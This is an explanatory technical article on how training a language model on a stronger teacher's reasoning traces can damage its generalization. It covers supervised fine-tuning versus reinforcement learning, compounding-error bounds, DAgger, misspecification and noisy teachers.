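# Why imitating a more capable model's reasoning can damage generalization

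## What it means to train a model on another's reasoning

Large language models often write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer a question. Developers collect traces from a teacher, which can be a strong model or human experts, and train another model, the student, to produce similar text. When the teacher is a model, people usually call this distillation.

The practice is common. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic called it "widely used and legitimate" even while accusing three Chinese laboratories of doing it to Anthropic's models without permission. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) and found that distillation in China had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industry.

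Imitating a more capable model's reasoning often works. But sometimes the student ends up worse than if it had learned from a weaker teacher or only from its own attempts, and sometimes it ends up worse than it was before training.

### How a model writes, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the question and everything it has written so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as a sequence of decisions. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the model is a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each next action in each situation.

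The probability that a policy π writes a whole trace y in answer to a question x is then a product, with one factor for each token:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

There is one factor for each token in the trace, and the number of tokens is called the horizon. Each token the model writes becomes part of the context for choosing the next, so one odd choice early on can change everything after it.

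Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on chosen example texts, in this case a teacher's traces. At each position in a trace, the student receives the teacher's text up to that point and assigns a probability to the token the teacher wrote next. Training adjusts the student's parameters to raise that probability by reducing the sum of −log π(next token | text so far) over the trace, where π is the probability the student assigns. A token the student expected with 90% probability adds about 0.1 to that sum, while one it expected with 2% probability adds about 3.9.

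According to *On-Policy Distillation*, an account by the AI company Thinking Machines of its training methods, the student moves toward each token in proportion to how unlikely it was to write that token itself, so the most surprising tokens change it the most. The size of this change doesn't depend on whether a token is surprising because it carries a clever idea or because the teacher likes to open with a different phrase, or on whether the student could have worked out the step. Throughout training, the student continues only text the teacher wrote.

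Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains the student on its own text, without showing it a solution. The student writes several complete attempts at a problem, and a grader gives each one a reward. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Training then makes the better-scoring attempts more probable and the others less probable.

The feedback carries little information, though. A zero at the end of a trace of several thousand tokens doesn't show where the mistake was. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are equal and the student learns nothing from that problem. Mendes, Park and Ritter point out in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) that this happens on the hardest problems, which are the ones developers would most like the model to learn from.

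### One problem, two solutions

Take the problem 98 × 102. An expert might write:

> 98 × 102 = 100² − 2²
> = 10,000 − 4
> = 9,996

The first line hides a step. It is valid because 98 is 100 − 2 and 102 is 100 + 2, and because the middle terms cancel when one multiplies out the brackets. An expert has no need to write that down. A weaker student, left to itself, might produce this:

> 102 is 100 + 2. 98 × 100 = 9,800 and 98 × 2 = 196, so the total is 9,996.
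> Is there a way to use 100 × 100? 98 is 100 − 2 and 102 is 100 + 2.
> Multiplying out gives 10,000 + 200 − 200 − 4 = 9,996.
> The middle terms cancel, and both methods give 9,996.

Training the student on its own longer solution is on-policy, while training it on the expert's three lines is off-policy because someone else wrote them. Both solutions are correct, and the expert's is clearly better mathematics.

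SFT on the expert's solution raises the probability of "100² − 2²" immediately after "98 × 102 =". This is a useful shortcut for a student that can multiply out the brackets without writing down the steps. A student that can't may instead learn a different rule that also fits the example, such as "for two numbers on either side of 100, write 100² and subtract the product of the gaps". For 97 × 102, that rule gives 10,000 − 3 × 2 = 9,994. The correct answer is 9,894, because the middle terms, +200 and −300, no longer cancel. The longer solution includes the line 10,000 + 200 − 300 − 6, which would have exposed the error.

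Something like this toy example seems to happen with real expert solutions. Mendes and colleagues took 417 problems from a US high-school mathematics competition that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts, and trained the model directly on human-written solutions. It then did very well on those problems, but on new competition problems it did worse than the untrained model. They attribute the drop to steps that the solutions leave out, which a human reader fills in but the model needs to write. Human solutions also contain no wrong turns or corrections, so the skipped steps may be only part of the cause.

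On-policy training is not always the better choice, because off-policy text can contain methods that the student would almost never find by itself, whereas on-policy training mostly improves what the student can already do some of the time. Thinking Machines compares off-policy imitation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are superb but occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches. RL is more like playing game after game without a coach and learning only who won. Off-policy imitation is also prone to compounding error, in which an early mistake leads the student into situations that its training data did not cover, and so to more mistakes. Laboratories have tried to combine the two approaches in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the trace and the teacher assigns a probability to each token.

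"Off-policy" is easy to confuse with "offline", which Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, reserve for learning from a fixed collection of texts, whoever wrote them. A student's own traces are on-policy when it writes them, but they become off-policy if it trains further, because its policy has changed.

### Imitation often works

Training on a stronger model's reasoning has had large successes. Thinking Machines used plain off-policy SFT to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small model with no previous training in long reasoning, on responses to 400,000 prompts from the stronger reasoning model QwQ-32B. The student then solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2024, the same competition that Mendes and colleagues drew on.

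Training on another model's reasoning can improve a student with very little data. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on just 20 traces from a preview version of QwQ-32B. The fine-tuned model solved 17.1% of 256 hard competition problems, compared with 11.7% for a mathematics model more than twice its size. Twenty examples can't teach much mathematics, so the traces presumably drew out a way of reasoning that the student was already capable of.

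In the same experiment, training on human-written solutions failed. The team asked former competition contestants to write detailed solutions to 50 problems, and revised these three times to make them more exploratory, with phrases like "But wait..." and sections on special cases. Students trained on the four versions scored between 3.9% and 5.5%, while a student trained on QwQ's traces for the same problems scored 19.3%. The human solutions were careful and about as long as QwQ's traces.

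Researchers have argued for some time about whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generalizes. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) traces the sceptical view to Chu and colleagues, who found in 2025 that performance on unfamiliar variants of a card game and a navigation task fell steadily during SFT. They concluded that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reported that SFT can generalize as well as RL given enough data from a suitable source. Both results can be true, and part of the disagreement arises because people use "worse" in different senses.

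### Three kinds of damage

**Relative damage** means that the student does worse than it would have done with a weaker teacher or with its own traces, though it may still have improved. For example, a student that starts at 30% might reach 45% with the strongest available teacher but 55% with a weaker one. A developer who tried only the strongest teacher would call the result a success, and would need a second training run to see the loss. The size of such differences is hard to predict. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired five students with eleven teachers on the same 5,000 mathematics problems and found that results varied greatly from pair to pair. Song and Zheng cite work in which a larger teacher produced a weaker student.

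**Absolute damage** means that the student falls below its own starting level on the task it trained for. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, already a capable reasoning model, on programming solutions from the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Its score on OJBench, a set of programming contest problems, dropped from 18.75% to 8.73%. The damage was also relative, since the student stayed at 18.32% when it wrote five solutions to each problem and trained on the one the teacher rated best. The teacher's ideas do not seem to have caused the drop, because the score rose to 25.43% when the teacher wrote only the substance and the student wrote the connecting phrases.

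A student with little previous training in reasoning has less reasoning ability to lose. Qwen3-8B and the model in Mendes and colleagues' experiment had both been trained well past the base stage, while the big successes above started with base models. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement in the literature, but it can't explain all of it, because Du and colleagues' human-written solutions failed even when used to train a base model.

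**Collateral damage** means that the student gains on the trained task and loses elsewhere. Someone who tests only the trained task can miss it. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained small Llama models to match larger ones on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, and also tested them on seven unrelated benchmarks. With one standard measure of the distance between student and teacher, accuracy on the trained tasks was 71–73% whether the training took small steps or large ones. The average on the unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points with small steps but fell by 11 to 14 points with large ones. Neither result depended much on whose text the student trained on, so problems that appear after SFT are not necessarily the teacher's fault.

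When the student is tested also matters. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that during training on long traces, performance outside the trained subject first fell and then rose above its starting level, at least with good data and a strong enough student. Testing such a student too early would show a loss that longer training reverses.

Each result in the following sections has one or more of these labels. A study that made only one of the comparisons leaves open whether the other kinds of damage occurred.

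### The overseer question

An overseer is a model that judges, criticizes or scores the work of other models. Experts can write good reviews of difficult work, so their reviews are an obvious source of training data for overseers, and developers already use them. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes CycleReviewer, a model trained on a large set of paper reviews, whose decisions were right 74% of the time. But a review, like the expert's three-line solution, leaves out the work that produced it. An expert may need an afternoon to be able to write "The proof of Lemma 4 fails when n is even." SFT makes sentences like this more probable, and a model that could not have done the afternoon's work may learn mainly to write objections that resemble the expert's. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a person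 who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Adding the reviewer's reasoning to the training data does not always help. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) describes a test of this with models that review fiction, using reasoning from other models. Students trained on the final reviews alone almost always completed their reports, while those also trained on the reasoning often stopped before they reached the report.

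## How small imitation errors add up over a long chain of steps

Robotics researchers studied imitation long before anyone trained language models on reasoning traces. Much of their theory is about compounding error, where one mistake takes the student into unfamiliar situations, which lead to more mistakes.

People often apply the same argument to language models. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), for instance, starts from the concern that small errors compound when a model makes a long series of tool calls. The argument holds for some tasks, but it is weaker for written reasoning than it seems.

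### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from compounding errors can grow with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps in the task. Suppose the student chooses a different action from the teacher with probability e in the situations the teacher reaches, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss. Then the student's expected total loss exceeds the teacher's by at most e × H².

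*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) sketches the reasoning. The student stays on the teacher's path until its first slip. By step t it has had t chances to slip, so the probability that it has left the path is at most t × e. In the worst case, it gets every step after a slip wrong, so its expected loss at step t is also at most t × e. Adding this up over all H steps gives a total expected loss of at most e × H(H + 1)/2. This bound grows roughly with the square of H because a longer chain has both more chances to slip and more steps that a slip can spoil.

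Suppose two students have the same error rate on the teacher's recordings, e = 0.001 per step, and each works through a chain of H = 100 steps. The first gets every step wrong from its first slip onward, which averages 4.9 wrong steps per chain. The second recovers immediately after each slip and averages only 0.1.

| Steps in the task | Average loss if the student recovers at once | Average loss if it never recovers |
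|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Doubling the chain from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss of the student that never recovers. The growth eventually levels off because the student can't lose more than all H steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that no better bound holds in general. They cite an example by Kääriäinen that closely resembles supervised fine-tuning. A model learns to predict a sequence one item at a time, receiving the correct previous item during training but its own previous prediction in use. Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes matches the case where a single mistake makes every later prediction wrong until another mistake reverses it. With e = 0.001 and 100 items, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes,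 while a test that kept supplying the correct previous item would find 0.1.

### Asking the teacher about the student's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the teacher doing the task, and train the student on the recordings.
2. Let the student do the task, and record every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of those situations.
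4. Add the answers to the data and retrain the student on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the version that does best in a separate test.

In the early rounds, the teacher can also take some of the steps. Otherwise, an inaccurate first student may fill the data with situations that a better student would never reach.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off at any point. Plain cloning of a human driver did not improve with more data, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, the clone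 kept getting stuck against obstacles. The teacher always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the clone had no example of what to do when standing next to one.

DAgger's gain over cloning was much smaller in the paper's one experiment with text, where the model read handwritten words letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue. Cloning got 83.6% of the letters right and DAgger got 85.5%. A wrong guess in that task changes only a small part of the next input, since the image of the next letter stays the same. When a language model reasons, nearly everything after the question is its own writing, so in this respect its mistakes can do more harm.

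DAgger's guarantee depends on how much harm one wrong action can do. Suppose the student takes one wrong action and the teacher then takes over for the rest of the task. Let u be the largest extra cost that this can cause. With enough rounds and enough data, the student's expected extra cost is at most

u × e × H

plus a constant. Each of the H steps carries a chance e of a slip, and each slip costs at most u. Here e is the error rate in the situations that the student itself reaches. It can be higher than the error rate of a clone on the teacher's recordings, because the student now has to learn what the teacher would do in many odd situations as well as the normal ones.

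People call a task recoverable when u is small. If the teacher can recover from a wrong action within a few steps, u does not grow with H, and with u = 1 the loss in the example above is 0.1 steps. If one wrong action can ruin all the steps after it, u is about as large as H, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives three small artificial tasks that differ in how hard it is to recover from a mistake. When a single step is enough to recover, a clone's loss can still be on the order of e × H², presumably because its training data never included the recovering step. When recovery takes k steps, DAgger's loss is on the order of k × e × H. When recovery is impossible, every method considered, including DAgger, can have a loss on the order of e × H².

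### Can a chain of reasoning recover?

In a written solution, a false statement, such as a false lemma in a proof, is the equivalent of driving off the track. The writer can always correct it in a later line, but whether this happens depends on who continues the text.

If a student partway through a longer problem uses the bad shortcut that gives 97 × 102 = 9,994, a teacher that takes over at this point might recompute the product as 9,700 + 194 = 9,894 and continue from there. The mistake then adds only a line or two. Another teacher, just as good at solving the problem from the start, might reuse 9,994 without checking it and reach a wrong final answer. If the student has already submitted 9,994 as its answer, no teacher can correct it. Similarly, a false lemma can invalidate a whole proof unless someone catches it, for instance by testing it on an example, before building on it. So u depends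 on whether the teacher tends to check earlier steps, as well as on the task.

A student trained on polished solutions has the same problem as Mario. The human-written solutions that Mendes and colleagues used contain no mistakes, so the student never sees how to recover from one. Traces from reasoning models usually include second thoughts and corrections, so a student that imitates them gets some practice at recovery, but only from the teacher's mistakes, which may differ from its own.

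DAgger is less suited to language models than to driving karts. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) gives two reasons. DAgger requires the teacher to correct every step, but many of an agent's actions can be judged right or wrong only later, when a tool returns a result or the whole task fails. DAgger also assumes the teacher is always right, although teacher models make mistakes too.

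Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *How to Guide Your Learner* that recoverability requires every wrong action to do little harm, which is unrealistic wherever a single error can do serious damage. That is rarely the case when a model only writes out a calculation, but it may well be when the model can delete files or send messages.

### When asking the teacher doesn't help

Rajaraman and colleagues asked how well any method could do with limited data and no assumption about recoverability. They studied tasks with S possible situations, where the student has to learn what to do in each one separately, from N training runs of H steps each. They showed that for every learning method, there is a task on which the expected loss is at least on the order of S × H²/N.

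This holds even if the student can query the teacher about every situation it visits during those N runs, because some situations never come up in training. When the student reaches one later, it has to guess, and in the constructed task a wrong guess leads to further losses for the rest of the run. If the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, plain cloning also achieves a loss on the order of S × H²/N, so DAgger cannot improve on it in the worst case.

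According to later work that Liu and colleagues cite, DAgger has a provable advantage when the task is recoverable, because the amount of expert data it needs then grows with H rather than H². *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) adds that one version of DAgger, in which the teacher annotates whole runs, needs no more data than cloning even when the task is not recoverable.

Ross and Bagnell had used an example task to show how bad cloning can be. A student that deviates from the teacher with probability e loses on the order of e × H² on that task. Rajaraman and colleagues also noticed that a student trained by cloning makes no errors on it after seeing a single recording. The example therefore shows how much a given error rate can hurt a student, but not whether training would produce that error rate.

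This gap in the argument matters for language models. Their lower bound is also of little direct use for text, because S would be the number of possible unfinished texts, which is astronomically large. A language model can only do well by applying what it learned from some texts to others it has never seen.

### Why longer traces need not mean larger losses

In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that plain cloning works better than its reputation suggests. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, by Viano, Moulin, Foster and colleagues (2026), summarizes the 2024 result as showing that the apparent gap between cloning and interactive methods like DAgger disappears when the student can accurately represent the teacher's policy.

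The result relies on the logarithmic loss, which is the sum of −log token probabilities that SFT reduces. The probability of a whole trace is the product of its token probabilities, so this sum equals −log of the trace's probability. So although SFT computes its loss token by token, it trains the policy to make the teacher's complete traces as probable as possible, which is called maximum likelihood.

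To say how close such a student gets, one needs a distance between the teacher's distribution over whole traces, P, and the student's, Q. The squared Hellinger distance is

D² = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))²

where the sum runs over all possible traces y. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 2 if they have no trace in common.

A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose that training chooses among M possible policies, one of which is the teacher's, and that it has n traces to go on. Consider a wrong policy at distance D from the teacher's. Training can choose it only if it makes the n traces at least as probable as the teacher's own policy does. For one trace drawn from the teacher, the average value of √(Q(y)/P(y)) is exactly 1 − D²/2. For n independent traces, the average of the product is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nD²/2). The probability that the wrong policy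 matches or beats the teacher's can't be larger than this average. With M candidates, the probability that any policy this far away wins is at most M × exp(−nD²/2). It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that training chooses satisfies

D² ≤ 2 log(M/δ)/n.

The horizon H does not appear in this formula.

The distance D limits the reward the student can be expected to lose. If the teacher always writes the same trace for the same question, the probability that the student departs from it somewhere is at most D². If a complete trace can earn a total reward of at most R, the expected loss is at most R × D². If the teacher samples its traces, as language models usually do, the bound weakens to R × D. This bound shrinks more slowly as the number of traces grows, but neither bound contains H.

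For example, with a million candidate policies, 10,000 traces and δ = 1%, D² is at most 0.0037. A student of a deterministic teacher would depart from the teacher's trace on fewer than 0.4% of questions, whether the traces were 100 or 10,000 steps long.

This is consistent with the table above, where the losses grew quickly with H because e was held at 0.001 for every task length. With a fixed number of traces, longer traces contain more examples of what to write next, and training uses all of them to fit the same parameters. The error per step can therefore fall about as fast as the number of steps rises, which keeps e × H roughly constant.

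The argument requires the student to use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) does. If the student had to learn a separate rule for each step, the number of candidate policies would multiply with every step, so log M and the loss would both grow in proportion to H. The argument also requires the total reward to stay bounded as the traces get longer. If every step earned its own reward, R would grow with H. When both conditions fail, the two factors multiply and the loss again grows in proportion to H². Rajaraman and colleagues proved their lower bound in that setting, so the two results agree.

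Mathematics problems graded on the final answer meet the condition on reward, because a correct answer scores 1 however long the solution is. This alone removes one factor of H from the classical argument. With e = 0.001 and 100 steps, the chance of at least one slip is 9.5%, so the student's accuracy can be at most 9.5 percentage points below the teacher's, even if every slip makes the final answer wrong.

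The guarantee requires that the teacher's policy be among those the student could learn, a condition called realizability. This is the condition most likely to fail, because a small student may be unable to reproduce a large teacher's policy. The guarantee also covers only new questions from the same source as the training questions, not unfamiliar kinds of problems. And for a real language model, M is too large for the formula to give a useful estimate of the loss, though it still shows how the loss depends on length.

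Foster, Block and Misra ran experiments to test how a clone's shortfall relative to its teacher depends on the length of the run. They trained clones on a simulated walking robot, Walker2d, and on the Atari game BeamRider, and varied the horizon, or number of steps, which ranged from 50 to 300 in BeamRider. They rescaled the rewards so that longer runs did not earn more in total. The shortfall did not depend on the horizon in Walker2d, and it got slightly smaller as the horizon grew in BeamRider. Neither task involves written reasoning, but both are the type of sequential control problem for which researchers first developed the theory of compounding error.

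### Continuous actions bring the problem back

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that errors can compound far worse than quadratically in control systems, where an action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. A student can get very close to the teacher's angle but will almost never match it exactly. In one simple case they describe, the student's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the amount of data, n, grows, but the probability of an exact match stays at zero. The Hellinger distance between such a student and a deterministic teacher is therefore at its maximum, so the likelihood guarantee gives no useful bound.

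A student's imitation error can provably grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. In some systems, any smooth, deterministic student has an error in use that grows like 1.05^H times the error achievable on the teacher's recordings, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. This happens even in stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance die away if the system is left alone.

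The proof uses a pair of systems that the student doesn't have enough data to tell apart. Each teacher's corrections steady its own system but would make the other swing further and further. A student that imitates the recordings well therefore risks destabilizing the system it is in. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing gave larger errors at first but did better in the end than every trained student. Students that committed to several actions at a time did better than those that chose one at a time. The team also proved that plain cloning is safe when the recordings are varied enough.

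This is a worst case even for continuous actions. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, the clones did not get worse as the horizon grew.

The result has little bearing on text, because tokens are discrete. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 99% where the teacher gives it 100%, then 99 times out of 100 it writes exactly what the teacher would have written, leaving no small difference for later steps to magnify. The proof also assumes that the student doesn't know how the system will respond to its actions. In text without tool calls, the student does know, since the next situation is just the old text with one more token. Simchowitz and colleagues draw the same contrast, writing that for discrete tokens, compounding is at most polynomial in the number of steps, and training with the log loss may remove it altogether.

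### What compounding can and can't explain in language models

Training on the student's own situations seems to help language models that act as agents. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* tested a version of DAgger on software engineering tasks, with the student and the teacher taking turns within each attempt. Students with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters did better with this method than with SFT, on-policy distillation or GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. According to the paper, the gains came partly from better searching, editing and recovery over long tasks.

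A gain from DAgger is compatible with Foster, Block and Misra's result. An agent's commands change files and programs, and a small student probably can't reproduce its teacher's policy. Viano and colleagues argue that interaction can help most in that situation, because it reduces what the student must be able to represent. So the gain isn't by itself evidence that errors were growing with the square of the number of steps.

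More basically, the quadratic argument cannot by itself explain why imitation sometimes does damage, because it only bounds how far a student falls short of its own teacher. A student could fall well short of an excellent teacher and still be better than it was before, or better than a student that copied a mediocre teacher perfectly. To predict that the stronger teacher produces the worse student, we must also assume that the stronger teacher's traces are much longer, or that the student makes many more errors per step when imitating them.

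In Du and colleagues' experiment, student models learned far less from human-written solutions than from QwQ's traces, although the two sets were about equally long and covered the same problems. Length therefore doesn't seem to explain this difference. Compounding errors may have made it larger, but they can't explain why one set was so much harder to learn from than the other.

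## When the student cannot represent the teacher, or the teacher makes slips

Foster, Block and Misra's guarantee assumes that some setting of the student's parameters would reproduce the teacher's policy exactly. When no setting does, the problem is misspecified. The guarantee also measures success against the teacher whose traces the student saw, so a student that copies the teacher's slips still counts as a success. Misspecification becomes more likely as the teacher gets more capable, and slips can do more harm as traces get longer.

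### Why stronger teachers are harder to represent

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and a large model can do more per token than a small one. In the example of 98 × 102, the expert noticed that both numbers are 2 away from 100 and wrote "100² − 2²" straight away. A student that has to write this check down can't reliably put a high probability on the right next token, because that token depends on a result it hasn't worked out yet. The more a teacher works out silently, the more such tokens its traces contain. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example of misspecification.

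A student that can't represent the teacher's way of writing may still be able to solve the problem by a longer route. A student can also sometimes represent a stronger teacher. If a laboratory makes the teacher by training a copy of the student further, the student could have the same parameters as the teacher, so the imitation problem is realizable.

### Next-token training can pick the wrong student

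Suppose the best student available is at a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the teacher. One would hope that training finds a student about that close. Rohatgi and colleagues show that next-token training can instead produce a student whose squared distance is of order

min(1, ε² × H)

however much data it gets. They call the ratio between the distance that training achieves and the best possible distance the approximation factor. Here it grows in proportion to the length of the trace. With ε² = 0.001 and H = 500, the squared distance is of order 0.5, leaving out constants, although a student at 0.001 was available.

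Their proof uses a teacher that always writes the same trace for the same question, and only two possible students. Filling in ε² = 0.001 and 500 tokens gives the following case:

- Student A matches the teacher except on one question in 1,000, where it gives each of the teacher's 500 tokens a probability of only 1/2.
- Student B gets those rare questions right, but on another 35% of questions it writes a wrong first token one time in five.

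Student A is clearly the better imitator. It departs from the teacher on 0.1% of questions, and student B on 6.9%. But on each rare question student A has a log loss of 500 × log 2, or about 347, which averages out at 0.35 over all questions. Student B's average is only 0.08, so SFT picks student B. (Constants matter in this example. The squared distances are about 0.002 and 0.07, so the loss from picking the wrong student is 37-fold and not 500-fold.)

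A completely failed trace adds at most one wrong answer, but its log loss grows with every token. The loss from long traces on questions the student cannot answer can therefore outweigh small losses on many ordinary questions. This is a worst case, because a real network has far more than two options and can often memorize a few rare traces without getting worse elsewhere. The problem also goes away if the best student gives none of the teacher's traces an extremely low probability, such as the 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ that Student A gives the rare ones.

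Extra data doesn't close this gap, so the problem is more than slow learning, and the gap could produce relative damage. Suppose a strong teacher is right 95% of the time and a weak one 80%. A student that reproduces the weak teacher exactly scores 80%. If misspecification lowers its score by 20 points with the strong teacher, it scores 75%. The theorem allows this outcome but doesn't predict it, since a trace that differs from the teacher's can still end in the right answer. The theorem doesn't involve the student's starting level, so it can't establish absolute damage. Like the earlier guarantee, it covers only new questions from the same source as the training questions.

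### What a better training method could fix

The growth with H is avoidable in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt a method from statistics, the ρ-estimator, which compares every candidate student with every other on whole traces. Each trace contributes a score between −1 and 1, so no single trace can dominate. This rule selects student A. However long the traces are, the chosen student's squared distance is at most a constant times the best possible, plus an error that shrinks with more data. But the method has to search over pairs of policies at once, which makes it impractical for a large model.

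Probably no fast substitute works in every case. The team studied a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the last layer. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can bring the approximation factor close to a constant for all such models. This result does not rule out a factor like √H. For a vocabulary of two tokens, the team found an algorithm that learns K tokens at a time and reduces the factor to about H/K, but the computation it needs rises steeply with K.

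The hardness result doesn't apply when the student has access to the probabilities the teacher gives to its own tokens. A simple way to use them is to mix a little of the teacher's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm, which limits how much one surprising token can add to the loss. But the approximation factor still grows roughly with H.

Training the student on its own text does not avoid this problem if the method still fits each step separately. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any such method has an approximation factor of at least order H in the worst case, even with unlimited data. This result covers some objectives used in online imitation, including Forward, an older relative of DAgger that trains one policy per step on the situations its earlier policies reach. The proof is a limited guide to practice because its students have a separate rule for each step,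 unlike a transformer, and its best student is at a squared distance of only 2⁻ᴴ from the teacher. At H = 500, that distance is too small to measure even when multiplied by 500. The paper leaves open whether other interactive methods can do better.

### A teacher that makes slips

Misspecification can't explain everything. On-policy distillation often does better than SFT even when the student and the teacher have the same architecture. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, propose that the reason is noise in the teacher. In their model, a clean expert follows a good policy π*, but the student only has access to a noisy version:

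noisy expert = (1 − η) × π* + η × ν

At each step, the noisy expert acts as the clean expert would with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws its action from a distribution of slips, ν. The student should end up as good as the clean expert.

Cloning the noisy expert as it stands is no harder than before. Getting rid of the slips is what costs data. Suppose the clean expert is deterministic, and training chooses among M policies using n traces, as in the earlier formula. Even when the method knows η and ν, the bound on the squared distance from the clean expert becomes, leaving out constants,

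(1 − η)^−(H+2) × log(M/δ)/n.

This is the old bound times a factor that grows exponentially with H. With η = 0.02, the factor is about 59 for 200 steps and about 600 million for 1,000 steps. The number of traces needed for a given accuracy grows by the same factor.

The reason is that a trace of H steps contains no slip with probability (1 − η)ᴴ. For η = 0.02, that is 1.8% at 200 steps and about one in 600 million at 1,000. In the worst case, nothing after a slip shows what the clean expert would have done, so only slip-free traces carry information about the late steps. Sriraman and colleagues also construct tasks where exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that learns from a fixed set of traces. Their lower bound is smaller by a factor of about 1/η, or 50, so it is about 1 at 200 steps and 12 million at 1,000. A 2% slip rate can therefore be a serious problem over a few thousand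 steps, but the bound doesn't establish this for a few hundred.

Slips in written reasoning usually do less damage than this. A teacher that miscopies a number may correct it two lines later, and the rest of the trace is then still useful. Developers can also discard traces with wrong final answers, which removes many of the slips that matter.

Querying the expert along the student's own path, as DAgger does, avoids the exponential growth. An expert's slip spoils one label but never enters the student's text, so it can't affect later steps. Over many queries the slips average out. The number of rounds needed by the team's algorithm, NAIL, grows with H² in general. For a deterministic expert whose slips spread thinly over many possible tokens, a variant needs a number of rounds that doesn't depend on H, even if the noise is unknown. For this variant, noise of η = 0.02 multiplies the bound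 by only about 1.04.

This theorem is about slow learning. It shows that a student trained on a fixed set of noisy traces falls short of an expert that nobody observed. It does not show that the student ends up worse than it started or worse than a student of a weaker teacher.

### Two experiments with noisy teachers

Sriraman and colleagues first trained one-layer transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down the running sum after each number. Their noisy teacher replaced each digit with a random one 20% of the time, and after its first error it wrote only random digits. Only about 0.3% of its traces had no errors. SFT learned fastest from a clean teacher but nothing from the noisy one, even after more than a million traces, while practical versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

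Standard on-policy distillation also failed with the noisy teacher. It differs from NAIL in that the student samples tokens according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. Sampling adds errors, and in this experiment the teacher's feedback became random after any error in the student's text. The task was designed this way to reproduce the theory's worst case. With shorter sums and milder noise, SFT on noisy traces sometimes did better than SFT on clean ones, possibly because the errors showed the student unusual situations.

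The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with a Gemma 3 teacher of 1 billion parameters and a student of 270 million. The student scored 9.09% before training. The "clean" teacher, sampled at the normal temperature of 1, scored 59.89%. The "noisy" teacher was the same model sampled at temperature 4, which flattens the probabilities so much that the model often wrote random characters and scored 0%.

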